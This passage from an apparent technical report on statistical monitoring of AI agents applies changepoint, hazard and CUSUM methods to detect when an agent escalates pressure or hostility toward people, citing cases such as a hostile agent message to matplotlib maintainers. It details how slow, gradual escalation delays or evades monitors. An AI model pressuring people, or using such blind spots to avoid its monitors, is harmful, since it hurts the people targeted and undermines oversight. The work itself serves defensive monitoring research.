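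Their best-known example is from April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones share index dropped 150 points within seconds and then recovered. The standard method found three changes that day, and the robust one found none. Ignoring the drop is correct for someone studying the market's general level.

A robust detector would give little weight to a single extreme score, such as that of the matplotlib attack. That would be wrong for a monitor of pressure, because one vicious message can do serious harm even if the agent is polite afterwards. *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) describes a non-Bayesian method with the same problem. The method caps the influence of any one value, and the paper shows that only such a cap protects against arbitrarily extreme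 values. An operator who uses a robust detector for the long-term trend therefore has an even greater need for a separate threshold on single scores.

### When a slow rise looks like a staircase

Robustness to outliers doesn't help with a slow escalation, which may contain no extreme scores. The algorithm assumes flat stretches between changes, so it can only describe a slope as one or more steps. In the sample history, the most likely single starting point for a new run is interaction 13, halfway up the rise. Over a longer escalation, the algorithm could find several successive steps, each slightly higher than the last.

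A series of small steps hides the escalation in two ways. The most recent change is only the latest step, so a reviewer who reads from that point would miss most of the build-up. The model also estimates a new mean for each run, so the raised level becomes the reference for the next change, a milder form of the weakness of a rolling baseline. A monitor can reduce both problems by keeping the full list of probable changes and comparing each run's mean with a frozen baseline instead of with the previous run.

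Alternatively, the model can allow for slopes. Knoblauch and colleagues treat each stretch as a linear regression, which predicts the score from other known quantities. They did not test this on gradual rises, but including the interaction number among those quantities would give each stretch its own slope as well as its own level. A change could then be the point where a flat line starts to climb. However, a slope takes more scores to estimate than a mean. A rising stretch might also count as normal once the model has learned it, so the alarm would have to depend on the slope or on the distance from the original baseline.

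Even a perfect model of the slope adds only a little evidence when the history is short. For a change at interaction 9, the log-likelihood ratio at interaction 19 is 5.3 if the model assumes a step of one standard deviation, and 6.6 if it assumes the true rise of 0.15 per interaction. At interaction 14, the figures are only 0.5 and 1.1. The early scores of a slow escalation are close to the baseline, so they provide little evidence of a change under any model.

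### Change points in political podcasts

The closest published test on hostile talk used recorded conversations and detected changes after the conversations had ended. In *Toxicity Begets Toxicity*, Rizwan, Deb and colleagues (2025) transcribed 12,322 episodes of 52 American political podcasts. They divided the speech into segments of up to about a minute and scored each for toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, an automatic scoring tool. They defined a toxic conversation chain as a segment scoring at least 0.7, together with the ten segments before it and the ten after it.

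For the change-point test, Rizwan and colleagues chose the 100 chains with the most toxic peaks from right-leaning podcasts and another 100 from left-leaning ones. Three annotators marked the points where the tone, topic or toxicity shifted, and a point counted if most of them agreed on it. The researchers tried five standard segmentation algorithms, none of them Bayesian, with four measures of how well a segment holds together. Only one measure, a kernel called rbf that compares how similar the segments are, produced any change points. It worked with the algorithms Pelt, KernelCPD, BottomUp and BinSeg, but not with Window. Since such algorithms usually depend on a setting that controls how many changes they report, the failures may be due more to the settings than to the conversations.

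KernelCPD was the best of the four. The researchers compared it with language models that received the toxicity scores along with the transcript or the audio.

| Podcasts and margin of error | KernelCPD: reported changes that were right | KernelCPD: marked changes found | GPT-4o with audio: reported changes that were right | GPT-4o with audio: marked changes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning, one segment | 47% | 76% | 52% | 49% |
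| Right-leaning, four segments | 50% | 82% | 67% | 66% |
| Left-leaning, one segment | 30% | 45% | 47% | 42% |
| Left-leaning, four segments | 57% | 74% | 72% | 61% |

A margin of four segments is generous because a chain has only 21 segments, and a guess near the middle would count as correct if the change were in any of nine of them. With a margin of one segment, about half of the changes that GPT-4o with audio reported were wrong, as were more than half of those that KernelCPD reported.

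Rizwan and colleagues suggest that these methods could monitor conversations in real time, but they did not test this. Every algorithm had access to the ten segments after the peak when locating the changes, which an online detector would not have. The study therefore has no figures for detection delay. It also has none for false alarms in calm conversations, because every chain was chosen for its toxic peak, which is always in the same position. A fair online test would feed a detector whole episodes one segment at a time, including episodes with no toxic segment, and record when each alarm came.

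## What can a hazard model say about when pressure will turn into open hostility?

Cumulative sums and change-point methods estimate whether an agent's pressure has risen. A hazard model instead estimates the event hazard, which is the probability that a defined hostile event will happen at the next interaction, given that it has not happened yet.

The event hazard concerns something a reader can find in the messages, such as a threat, so a model can learn it from past histories and revise it after every score. It differs from the change rate of the Bayesian methods, which Adams and MacKay call the hazard. That rate concerns changes in behaviour, which are hidden and may never lead to open hostility.

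### Events, survival and histories that end early

The event needs a definition that two reviewers would apply in the same way. "The first message that insults or threatens the other person" is usable, but "the point where the relationship breaks down" is not. If h(u) is the event hazard at interaction u, the survival probability is the chance of getting through interaction t without the event:

survival to t = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

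With a constant hazard of 2%, survival after ten interactions is 0.98^10, or 82%.

Many histories end before any open hostility occurs, because the agent finishes its work or the researchers stop collecting data. Statisticians call such a history censored. It shows that hostility had not occurred by the last recorded interaction, but not whether it would have occurred later.

The correct method counts each history for as long as it lasted, including censored histories, which end without turning hostile. In a made-up example, 10 of 100 histories turn hostile during the first ten interactions, and another 40 end quietly after the tenth. Of the 50 that continue, 5 turn hostile by interaction 20. The risk is 10% in each half, so the chance of reaching interaction 20 without hostility is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the risk of hostility by then is 19%. Counting the 40 short histories as safe would give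 15%, and leaving them out would give 25%.

### Endings that compete with the event

This calculation assumes that the histories that ended were as likely to turn hostile as those that continued. That is reasonable when data collection stops on a fixed date, but not when a maintainer closes a thread because it is getting unpleasant. Closing the thread is a competing event because it prevents any later hostility there.

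Suppose that at each interaction an open thread has a 5% chance of turning hostile (the event hazard) and a 20% chance of being closed. Over ten interactions, about 19% of threads turn hostile, because most close first. If the analyst treats closures as censoring, the estimate is 40%, the risk if nobody closed any threads. A maintainer deciding whether to leave a thread open needs the 40% figure, while a project estimating how many incidents to expect needs the 19% figure.

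The other person may also give in. In the xz campaign, Collin handed over much of his control without the messages ever becoming much more hostile. A model that predicted only insults and threats would have recorded no event, although the pressure may well have worked. A model of this kind of pressure should count concessions as a separate type of event.

### A logistic model for the next interaction

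Interactions come one at a time, so the simplest hazard model is a logistic regression:

ln(h/(1 − h)) = a + b₁ × current score + b₂ × accumulated score + b₃ × recent slope + b₄ × recent refusals.

The left side is the log-odds of a hostile event at the next interaction, and every input on the right is known before that interaction. The accumulated score can be the cumulative sum. The slope is that of a straight line fitted to recent scores, such as the last five. Refusals are the number of the agent's requests that the other person has recently turned down. They add information that scores of the agent's own messages lack.

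To fit the model, an analyst turns each interaction into a row of data, with a 1 if the event came next and a 0 if it did not. A censored history contributes only zeros. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) describes a more general version, called survival stacking, which lets ordinary yes-or-no classifiers predict when an event will happen but can take a lot of computing.

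The next table applies the model to interaction 18 of the sample history. The weights and the two refusals are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Input | Value | Assumed weight | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −4.00 |
| Current score | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Cumulative sum | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Slope of last five scores | 0.14 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| Recent refusals | 2 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
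| Total | | | −1.60 |

Log-odds of −1.6 correspond to an event hazard, h, of 1/(1 + e^1.6), or 16.8% per interaction. If every input were zero, the log-odds would be −4 and the hazard 1.8%. If the inputs stay constant over five interactions, the probability of at least one event is 1 − (1 − h)^5. That gives 8.7% for log-odds of −4 and about 60% for −1.6.

Holding the inputs constant is a strong assumption, because in a real escalation they would keep rising and 60% would be too low. Forecasting further ahead requires a second model to predict the inputs. Under the assumed weights, one refusal with everything else at zero raises the hazard only from 1.8% to 2.8%, so this model would not have given a useful warning of the matplotlib attack.

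### The Cox model with changing inputs

The most widely used hazard model, which the statistician David Cox published in 1972, separates the effect of time from the effect of the inputs:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁(t) + b₂x₂(t) + …).

The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the risk at time t when all the inputs are zero, and it can have any shape. It is unrelated to the baseline of pressure scores. The inputs x₁(t), x₂(t) and so on can change after every interaction, and their combined effect multiplies the baseline hazard.

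Cox's method estimates the weights without knowing h₀(t). Each time a history turns hostile, the method compares it with all the histories still running at that time. Suppose three histories are still running at interaction 12, and their inputs multiply the baseline hazard by 4, 1 and 1. If exactly one turns hostile, the probability that it is the one with the highest risk is 4/6, whatever the baseline hazard is. The method chooses the weights that make the observed events most probable.

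These comparisons rank histories by risk but do not give the probability of hostility, which requires estimating h₀(t) afterwards. The model also assumes proportional hazards, so a given input value multiplies the risk by the same factor at interaction 3 as at interaction 30. That may not hold for a second refusal, which may raise the risk more early in a relationship than later. When time is counted in whole interactions, the logistic model is usually easier to use, because many events share the same interaction number and Cox's method was designed for continuous time.

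### How quickly GitHub threads turn toxic

The closest published data on timing come from people arguing on GitHub. For *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran and colleagues assembled 198 threads that turned toxic after a non-toxic opening post, most of them from the locked threads of Ehsani and colleagues. Two of the researchers looked for derailment points, comments where a discussion stops being productive and turns negative. In 34 of the threads (17%), no derailment point preceded the toxicity, and the two could not agree on five others. The team compared the remaining 159 derailed threads with 207 non-toxic threads from the same projects.

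The median distance from the first derailment point to the first toxic comment was 3 comments. About 46% of the derailed threads turned toxic within 8 hours of that point and 64% within 24 hours, but just over 25% took more than 7 days. The counts behind these percentages give an approximate hourly rate for each period.

| Time since first derailment point | Threads not yet toxic at the start | Threads that turned toxic | Approximate rate per hour |
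|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 hours | 159 | 73 | 7.7% |
| 8 to 24 hours | 86 | 29 | 2.6% |
| 1 to 7 days | 57 | 17 | 0.25% |
| More than 7 days | 40 | 40 | Unknown |

The hazard per hour is therefore highest right after the first derailment point and about thirty times lower after the first day. The hazard per comment seems to fall much less. A constant hazard of 16% per comment would give the observed mean distance of 6.1 comments between derailment and open hostility, and a median of 4, close to the actual median of 3. Much of the hourly decline may reflect threads going quiet. A monitor that checks once a day would miss the most dangerous hours, but one that lowered its estimate after a few silent days could underestimate the risk when the conversation resumed.

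All of these rates are too high to apply to ordinary threads, because every timed thread was chosen for having turned toxic, which leaves out threads that derailed and then recovered. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), a study of conversations on a social network for AI agents, separates whether a comment ever gets a reply from how quickly the reply comes. The GitHub timing covers only the equivalent of reply speed, which is how quickly a derailed thread turns toxic. To estimate the chance that it turns toxic at all, researchers would also have to mark the derailment points in threads that stayed civil.

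How often toxicity comes without warning also depends on what counts as a warning. *Understanding and Predicting Derailment*, Imran and colleagues' earlier study, counted only uncivil comments, and 75 of its 202 toxic threads (37%) had none before the first toxic comment. The later study also counted signs such as strained politeness, which probably explains much of the drop to 17%. But its annotators knew that the threads ended badly, and strained politeness is easier to recognise as a warning in hindsight.

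### The GitHub forecaster

Imran and colleagues also built a forecaster, but it uses a prompted language model, not a hazard model. They first prompt the model to summarise how the participants treat each other, leaving out the technical content. They then give it only the summary and prompt it for a probability from 0 to 1 that the conversation will become toxic.

With the Qwen model and an alarm threshold of 0.3, the forecaster had an F1 score of 0.901. It caught 137 of the 159 derailed threads and wrongly flagged 8 of the 207 non-toxic ones. This test left out 34 threads that derailed without warning. If the forecaster had missed all of those, its recall would have been 71% instead of 86%. On 308 older GitHub threads from another research group, 65 of them toxic, its best F1 score fell to 0.797.

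The forecaster's probability has no time limit, so the predicted toxicity could come in the next comment or a month later. The test also gave the model an unrealistic advantage. For each toxic thread, the model received every comment before the first toxic one, a stopping point nobody could identify in real time.

Qwen's scores are not reliable as probabilities either. About 94% of the threads it scored at 0.3 or higher were toxic, compared with 43% of the whole sample. At a threshold of 0.1, it flagged nearly every thread. A monitor could still use these scores as one input to a hazard model, which would learn from labelled histories how much risk each score represents.

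When the researchers removed the instruction to track how the tone evolved, the F1 score fell from 0.901 to 0.831. This was the largest drop from removing any one of four parts of the prompt, and it also supports including a measure of change among the inputs.

### Survival models on conversations

*Survival text regression for time-to-event prediction in conversations* (De Kock and Vlachos, 2021) was an early attempt to predict when a personal attack would occur. It used 3,466 conversations among Wikipedia editors, of which 1,569 contained an attack, and treated the others as censored. After each comment from the fifth onward, the models estimated how many comments remained before an attack. Their inputs included the average so far and the slope of politeness, word sentiment and reply times.

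Concordance measures a model's accuracy as the share of comparable pairs of conversations it puts in the right order. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. A Cox model scored 0.605, DeepHit, a neural network, scored 0.627, and ordinary linear regression scored 0.497. DeepHit ranked a conversation with an attack as more urgent than one without in only 57.75% of comparisons, so it would be a poor guide to which conversation a moderator should read first.

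The data may make survival models look worse than they are. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) points out that the Wikipedia collection excludes conversations with rude comments before the final turn. This removed much of the visible build-up that a pressure monitor would use. De Kock and Vlachos also treated a civil ending as censoring, although a finished conversation can't produce an attack unless somebody reopens it.

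Many conversations become tense and then recover. Kim and colleagues had nine volunteers read Reddit arguments one comment at a time and stop when they expected a personal attack. In their second round, the volunteers raised false alarms in 15.6% of civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for the best existing model on the same sample. The volunteers missed more of the real attacks, but their overall accuracy was similar. Of the model's alarms, 61% came just before its own estimate of the tension fell, compared with 24% of the volunteers' alarms.

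Kim and colleagues trace part of the problem to training. The labels show only whether a conversation ended in an attack, so developers usually train forecasters on everything up to the last comment, which favours immediate tension over long-term patterns. A discrete-time hazard model is trained on every interaction, including tense ones that were not followed by hostility. Its estimate can also fall again when the scores do. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) proposes measuring how well forecasters make such revisions, with separate rates for correct and incorrect ones.

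### When the model is the target

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival models to pressure in conversations, but with the AI as the target. After a language model answered a question correctly, it received up to eight scripted challenges, such as "That is a stupid response!" The event being modeled was its first wrong answer. The data covered nine language models and 36,951 turns.

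The main inputs measured drift, the change in meaning between messages. A sharp change in meaning from one challenge to the next raised the risk of a wrong answer, but its effect varied over the conversation, which violates the Cox model's assumption of proportional hazards. Accelerated failure time models, in which the inputs stretch or shrink the expected time to the event, gave more accurate probabilities.

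Li and colleagues then turned one of these models into a monitor that raised an alarm when the risk over the next two turns passed a threshold:

risk over two turns = 1 − survival to (t + 2) / survival to t.

In a test on 140 conversations, the monitor warned before the wrong answer in 76% of the 88 that failed, with a median lead of two turns. It also raised a false alarm in 19% of the 52 that did not fail. A simple limit on drift did worse, warning before 62% of the failures and raising false alarms in 32% of the other conversations. The same design could work for an agent's pressure on a person, but these percentages would not apply, because most of the test conversations failed within eight turns, whereas open hostility is rare.

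The paper's results on accumulated drift are inconsistent. One part reports that it protects a model from failing, while another places the conversations with the most accumulated drift in the high-risk group, with a median survival of 4.2 turns. The protective effect could also be an artefact. Longer conversations have more time to accumulate drift, so if the totals cover whole conversations, a high total partly reflects the model's survival. A pressure monitor trained on each history's final cumulative sum would have the same problem, so every input has to use only the messages available at that interaction.

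### Too few hostile events

Fitting a hazard model requires examples of the event, and open hostility is rare. Rahman and colleagues found 946 toxic conversations among 124,757 on GitHub. A common, though disputed, rule of thumb is to have at least ten events for each input, which means 40 events in total for the logistic model above. If interaction histories turned hostile as often as those conversations did, an operator would need about 5,300 histories to get 40 events.

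A record with no hostile events is weak evidence of safety. If an agent has had 300 interactions without one, its hazard could still plausibly be as high as 1% per interaction, which would give about a 10% chance of an event in the next ten. Modeling a milder event, such as the first uncivil comment, would provide more examples, but the model would then predict incivility rather than serious hostility.

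Because hostile cases are scarce, researchers often collect extra ones, which inflates the predicted risk. In *Toxicity Ahead*, 43% of the threads in the main test were toxic, compared with 0.76% in the sample from Rahman and colleagues. A logistic model trained on the first mix and used on the second would need 4.6 subtracted from its log-odds, which would turn a prediction of 50% into 1%. This correction assumes that the toxic and civil threads in the two samples are otherwise alike, but locked threads are probably more heated than most.

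### When moderators step in early

Good moderation can make dangerous histories look safe. In a made-up example, 100 histories reach the same high score, and 30 of them would turn hostile if left alone. Moderators close 30 of the 100, including 20 that would have turned hostile. Ten of the remaining 70 turn hostile. Counting the closed histories as safe gives an estimated risk of 10%. Treating them as censored gives 14%, which is still less than half the true risk of 30%, because the moderators mostly closed histories that would have turned hostile.

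This may already affect the GitHub data. Some of the 78 heated threads without an uncivil comment might have turned hostile if maintainers had not locked them. A successful monitor would make the problem worse, because its alarms would lead people to intervene. If an operator then retrained the monitor on the new histories, it would learn that high scores are rarely followed by hostility.

Operators should therefore record every intervention, with its reason and the scores at the time. They can then calculate limits on the true risk, which in the example are 10% if every closed history is counted as safe and 40% if all are counted as hostile. An analyst can narrow that range by giving extra weight to similar histories that moderators left alone, but this works only if moderators sometimes leave such cases alone and the records include whatever made them act. Holding back to collect better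 data would expose people to the hostility that the monitor is supposed to prevent.

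## How long does a gradual rise take to detect?

The delays calculated so far are for pressure that jumps to a new level and stays there. A gradual rise takes longer to detect because its early scores look almost the same as baseline scores. A normally distributed score with a mean μ standard deviations above the baseline adds μ²/2 to the log-likelihood ratio on average. The table compares the underlying rise in the sample history with a jump of one standard deviation at the same change point.

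| Interaction | Mean in the gradual rise | Evidence from this score | Total evidence, gradual rise | Total evidence, jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 17 | 1.35 | 0.91 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 7.3 | 6.0 |

The twelfth score of the rise provides 144 times as much evidence as the first. Half of the rise's scores have arrived by interaction 14, but they provide only a seventh of its evidence. The accumulated evidence for the gradual rise overtakes that for the jump at interaction 19, when the rise's mean is already well above the jump's.

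### The growth function

Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extended CUSUM theory to changes that keep developing. They still assume that scores are independent and that the baseline distribution is known, but they let each score after the change point have its own distribution.

The central quantity is the growth function g(n), the expected log-likelihood ratio of the first n scores after the change. For a jump of δ standard deviations, g(n) is the straight line δ²n/2, while for a gradual rise it starts almost flat and then steepens.

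The inverse, g⁻¹(x), is the number of scores needed to collect an amount of evidence x. Liang and colleagues proved that, as the average run length becomes very large, no detector can have a worst-case delay much below

g⁻¹(log(average run length)).

For a jump, this is the earlier delay formula, log(average run length)/D.

The result requires log g⁻¹(x) to become negligible compared with x as x grows, which means the number of scores needed must grow more slowly than exponentially with the evidence required. Any steady rise meets this condition, but a change that fades may not. If the evidence from the nth score shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the total grows only like log n. Collecting log(average run length) of evidence then takes about as many interactions as the average run length itself, so a real alarm would come no sooner than a false one.

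An agent that flares up and slowly calms down can still be detected, but later than one that stays at its new level. Liang and colleagues simulated a jump of one standard deviation that fades as n^(−0.2), which leaves about half of it after 38 scores. For an average run length of 930, the growth function implies a delay of about 38 scores, compared with 14 for a jump that lasts.

### A CUSUM that expects a rise

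An ordinary CUSUM treats every score after the change alike. A version designed for a rise has to expect low scores at first and higher ones later, so the log-likelihood ratio of a score depends on when the rise began. If μ_j is the expected mean of the jth score after the change, the log-likelihood ratio of score z_i for a rise starting at interaction k is

Z_{i,k} = μ_j z_i − μ_j²/2, with j = i − k + 1.

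For each possible start, the detector sums these values from that start through the latest score. It raises an alarm when the largest sum reaches the threshold. A threshold of log(target average run length) is high enough to guarantee at least that average run length, as in Lorden's proof.

This version has no simple recursion like Page's, because the most likely start of the rise can move to an earlier interaction as new scores arrive. Liang and colleagues give an example with exponential growth and scores of 1, 0 and 10. The most likely start is interaction 2 after two scores, but interaction 1 after three, because the score of 10 fits a longer rise better. The detector therefore has to keep old scores and reconsider them.

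The window-limited CUSUM reduces computation by considering only starting points within the last m interactions, which is unnecessary when the interaction history is short. Liang and colleagues proved that its detection delay approaches the lower limit as the average run length grows, provided that the window is longer than that limit.

On the sample history, a detector that expects a rise of exactly 0.15 per interaction reaches 4.5 at interaction 18, 6.6 at interaction 19 and 8.0 at interaction 20. A threshold of log 930, or 6.8, guarantees an average run length of 930, and the detector crosses it at interaction 20. That threshold is cautious, and any threshold between 4.5 and 6.6 would raise the alarm at interaction 19, the same time as the ordinary CUSUM. Knowing the exact slope therefore saves no time here, but it does improve the estimate of when the rise began. At interaction 19, the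 detector correctly places the onset at interaction 9, whereas the ordinary CUSUM placed it at interaction 11.

### Exponential growth and a COVID-19 wave

Liang and colleagues tested the method on simulated scores whose mean starts at a thousandth of a standard deviation and grows by about 49% per step. Windows of 12, 25 and 100 scores performed nearly identically, even though the shortest window was smaller than the detection delays. Collecting enough evidence for an average run length of 1,000 takes about 21 steps, but the mean grows so fast that more than 90% of that evidence comes from the last three, so a short window loses little. Raising the average run length to a million adds only one step.

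By step 21, however, the mean is three standard deviations above the baseline, so an ordinary limit on single scores would also be close to raising an alarm. Accumulation helps most when a rise is slow and steady, because a sharp rise after a long quiet start leaves little to accumulate.

The fading change gave the opposite result. Windows of 15 and 25 were shorter than the delays, and lengthening them improved performance significantly because the useful evidence was spread over many scores.

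Liang and colleagues also looked for the start of a new COVID-19 wave in Wayne County in Michigan, New York City and Hamilton County in Ohio. They took a four-day moving average of new cases as a share of the population and estimated the baseline from the 20 days before 15 June 2021. From that date they monitored for a wave of unknown size, timing and width. They used a 20-day window and a target of one false alarm per 1,000 days. The statistic stayed near zero at first, then crossed the threshold in all three places around late July.

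The example shows that the method can detect a rise in noisy real data, but not how quickly, because nobody knows the exact day each wave began. The four-day moving average also makes neighbouring values share most of their data. This conflicts with the assumption of independence, so the method may not meet its false-alarm target. Their model of a wave eventually subsides, which violates the growth condition, but they argue that this matters little if the alarm comes while cases are still rising.

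### The cube-root rule

A straight-line rise is the simplest model of slow escalation. If the mean rises by b standard deviations per interaction, the jth score after the change has mean bj and adds b²j²/2 to the expected evidence. The sum of the first n squares is roughly n³/3, so

g(n) ≈ b²n³/6.

Setting this equal to log(average run length) and solving for n gives

delay ≈ (6 log(average run length) / b²)^(1/3).

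For an average run length of 930, the rule gives a detection time of about 12 interactions at b = 0.15, 25 at b = 0.05 and 74 at b = 0.01. These first-order approximations include the score that triggers the alarm.

Halving the slope makes the delay about 1.6 times as long, whereas halving the size of a jump makes it about four times as long under the corresponding formula. A slower rise has more time to grow before it is detected, which partly offsets its smaller slope. The false-alarm rate has even less effect. At b = 0.15, tolerating ten times as many false alarms would shorten the delay by fewer than two interactions.

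The table checks the cube-root rule against run lengths that F. F. Gan published in 1992 for a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8 under a straight-line rise. R Documentation's *xDcusum.arl*, a manual page for statistical software, reproduces these values. Siegmund's approximation gives an average run length of about 740 for these settings, so the table applies the rule with that value.

| Rise per interaction | Cube-root rule | Published average | Mean score at that point |
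|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 21.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | 46 | 35.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 73 | 52.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 341 | 187 | 0.2 |

(The published averages appear to count one extra score with the old mean before the rise starts. In the sample history's terms, each is about one lower.)

The rule is accurate for slopes near 0.1, but it predicts detection too early for steep rises and too late for gentle ones. An ordinary CUSUM can detect a rise sooner than the rule predicts because the theoretical limit applies only to very large average run lengths. For slopes of 0.02 or less, the published values are a better guide. The software described in CRAN's *Package {spc}* (2025) can calculate run lengths under drift for other settings, including those of an EWMA.

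The last column shows that slower escalations are milder when the alarm comes, but the person has received more messages by then. The mean scores, added up until the average alarm, total 10 to 13 standard deviations for every slope from 0.5 to 0.01. By this crude measure, a CUSUM lets through roughly the same amount of extra pressure whether the agent applies it in 7 messages or in 52.

All these figures assume independent scores. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, removing the correlation shrinks the slope to about 0.58 of its original value. The cube-root rule then gives delays about 1.4 times as long, or roughly 18 interactions at b = 0.15.

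### When the slope is unknown

A monitor won't know in advance how fast an agent will escalate. Lorden's method for a shift of unknown size, the generalised likelihood ratio (GLR), can handle this if it fits a slope instead of a single shift. For a straight-line rise and n scores since the supposed start, the best slope and its log-likelihood ratio are

slope = Σ j z_j / Σ j²

log-likelihood ratio = (Σ j z_j)² / (2 Σ j²),

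where z_j is the jth of those scores.

At interaction 19 of the sample history, the best fit is a rise of 0.16 per interaction starting at interaction 9, which is very close to the truth. Its log-likelihood ratio is 6.6. But every start from interaction 5 to interaction 12 has a ratio within 0.5 of that, so the ratios give little information about exactly when the rise began. An earlier start with a gentler slope fits almost as well as a later start with a steeper one.

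As with an unknown shift, the GLR needs a higher threshold, and in the formula from Liang and colleagues, the increase grows with each extra unknown parameter. In their simulation of exponential growth, the GLR was given only a range for the growth rate, 0 to 0.5, and tried 50 values in it. With a long enough window, it still performed almost as well as a detector given the true rate of 0.4.

Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, calculate that the computation per score grows with the square of the window length. This matters for sensors that produce thousands of readings a second. A window of 30 messages requires around a thousand simple operations per message, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to score the message with a language model.

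Xie and colleagues propose a faster method, also called a window-limited CUSUM. It estimates the size of the shift from the last few scores and uses the estimate in Page's recursion for the next score. The baseline stays fixed, so the window does not hide a slow rise as a rolling baseline does. For an average run length of 930, their formula for the best window gives about 4 scores for a jump of one standard deviation and 15 for a jump of half that size. On a straight-line rise, the estimate would always lag slightly behind the true mean.

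The comparison used sudden shifts, with 1,000 simulated runs for each setting. With a window of 30 scores, the GLR detected a shift of one standard deviation faster than the new method, but it did much worse with a window of 10. It had no advantage for a shift of half a standard deviation and was clearly slower for a shift of 0.3 standard deviations. The comparison did not include gradual rises, so the ranking may not carry over to them.

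A simpler method is to run several ordinary CUSUMs with different allowances and raise an alarm when any of them crosses its threshold. Three CUSUMs need only three updates per score, but together they can raise up to three times as many false alarms as one. If each has an average run length of 930, the average run length of the combination could be as low as about 310.

Xie and colleagues proved that, for W of their detectors running side by side, raising the common threshold from log(average run length) to log(W × average run length) preserves the guarantee. The same argument applies to CUSUMs with different allowances. With three CUSUMs, each threshold rises by at most log 3, or 1.1, on the log-likelihood scale. For k = 0.5, that raises h from 5 to 6.1. On the sample history, the CUSUM reaches 5.8 at interaction 19 and 7.0 at interaction 20, so guarding against different slopes would delay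 the alarm by one interaction.

### Designing for the least detectable rise

Hou, Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes*, avoid estimating the slope. They assume that the monitor knows a minimum for the mean at each step after the change, and they design the detector for that minimum. If the true mean is higher, alarms come sooner on average, so the average delay is longest when the mean stays at the minimum.

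When the minimum is the same at every step, the result is an ordinary CUSUM with k equal to half the minimum. Hou and colleagues proved that it has the shortest worst-case delay of all detectors with the same average run length, even if the true mean changes in an unknown way above the minimum. It needs one update per score and no extra allowance for false alarms. If the minimum rises over time, the simple recursion no longer works.

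Slow pressure makes it hard to choose the minimum shift. In the sample history, the mean of the first score after the change is 0.15. Using that as the minimum gives k = 0.075, and keeping the average run length at 930 then requires a threshold of about 16.5. The sum is still below 12 at interaction 20. If the rise continued at the same pace, the alarm would come at about interaction 23, four interactions later than with k = 0.5.

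A monitor could instead set the minimum at 0.5 and use k = 0.25. The guarantee then starts only when the mean passes 0.5, at interaction 12. This treats smaller rises as unimportant for now, which is reasonable if project tone often drifts by that much anyway.

Hou and colleagues tested their CUSUM on real data from 35 flights approaching an airport near Pittsburgh. They converted each aircraft's distance over its last 100 seconds into a signal that strengthened as the aircraft approached, put 100 zeros before the signal, and added artificial noise with a standard deviation of 1. The CUSUM raised one false alarm and otherwise detected the aircraft after 10.8 seconds on average. But the signal jumped from zero to at least 0.64 when each aircraft appeared, and they took that minimum from the same 35 flights. An agent that starts with a rise of 0.15 would be harder to detect, and nobody would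 know its minimum beforehand.

### Escalations that end too soon

An alarm is useful only if it comes before the agent gets its way. Suppose that happens once the agent's messages average one standard deviation above the baseline. In Gan's figures, when the slope is 0.05, a CUSUM raises an alarm at that level, after about 20 messages. If the agent reaches the same level in ten messages, the alarm will usually come too late. If the other person holds out until the pressure reaches three standard deviations, about six messages are enough for the CUSUM to raise an alarm in time, but by then a limit on single scores would often raise one too.

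The xz campaign was near the lower end of this range. If one person wrote all eight messages and the pressure rose in a straight line from the first, it would have had to rise by about 0.3 standard deviations per message to trigger an alarm by the eighth message, and by more than 0.5 to trigger one by the fifth. If Ens was a separate person, his two messages could not have shown a trend.

Many quarrels are even shorter. In the derailed GitHub threads, the first toxic comment came a median of three comments after the first sign of trouble. Gan's figures imply that a CUSUM would need a rise of one to three standard deviations per comment to signal within three comments.

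## How many false alarms come from watching many histories?

If a detector has an average run length of 930 interactions, an agent that writes to someone once a week would set off a false alarm about once in 18 years. But a platform that watches 10,000 such relationships would get about 11 false alarms a week, even if no agent ever changed.

### From one history to ten thousand

Suppose the platform runs a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 on 10,000 histories of 20 interactions each. Dividing the 200,000 interactions by 930 gives 215 false alarms. The real number would be lower, roughly 140, because every sum starts at zero and usually needs several raised scores to reach 5. If ten of the histories escalate and the monitor catches all ten, about one alarm in 15 is correct (one in 22 if there are 215 false alarms). That is optimistic, because with realistic noise roughly a quarter of escalations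 like the sample history would not reach the threshold by interaction 20.

The share of alarms that are right is the precision:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Here π is the share of histories that escalate, d is the share of escalating histories that the monitor catches, and f is the share of calm histories with a false alarm. With d = 1 and f = 1.4%, precision is 7% if one history in 1,000 escalates, 42% if one in 100 does, and 89% if one in ten does. A detector that is reliable on one platform can therefore be nearly useless on another where escalation is rarer. There appears to be no published estimate of π for AI agents. If it equalled the 0.76% of GitHub conversations that Rahman and colleagues labelled toxic, precision would be about 35%, but a toxic conversation is not the same as an escalating relationship.

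Raising the threshold improves precision but misses more escalations. The run lengths and delays below come from Siegmund's approximation, and the false alarm counts come from division.

| Threshold (k = 0.5) | Average run length | False alarms in 10,000 calm histories | Scores to detect a shift of one standard deviation | Alarm in the sample history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 5 | about 930 | 215 | 10 | Interaction 19 |
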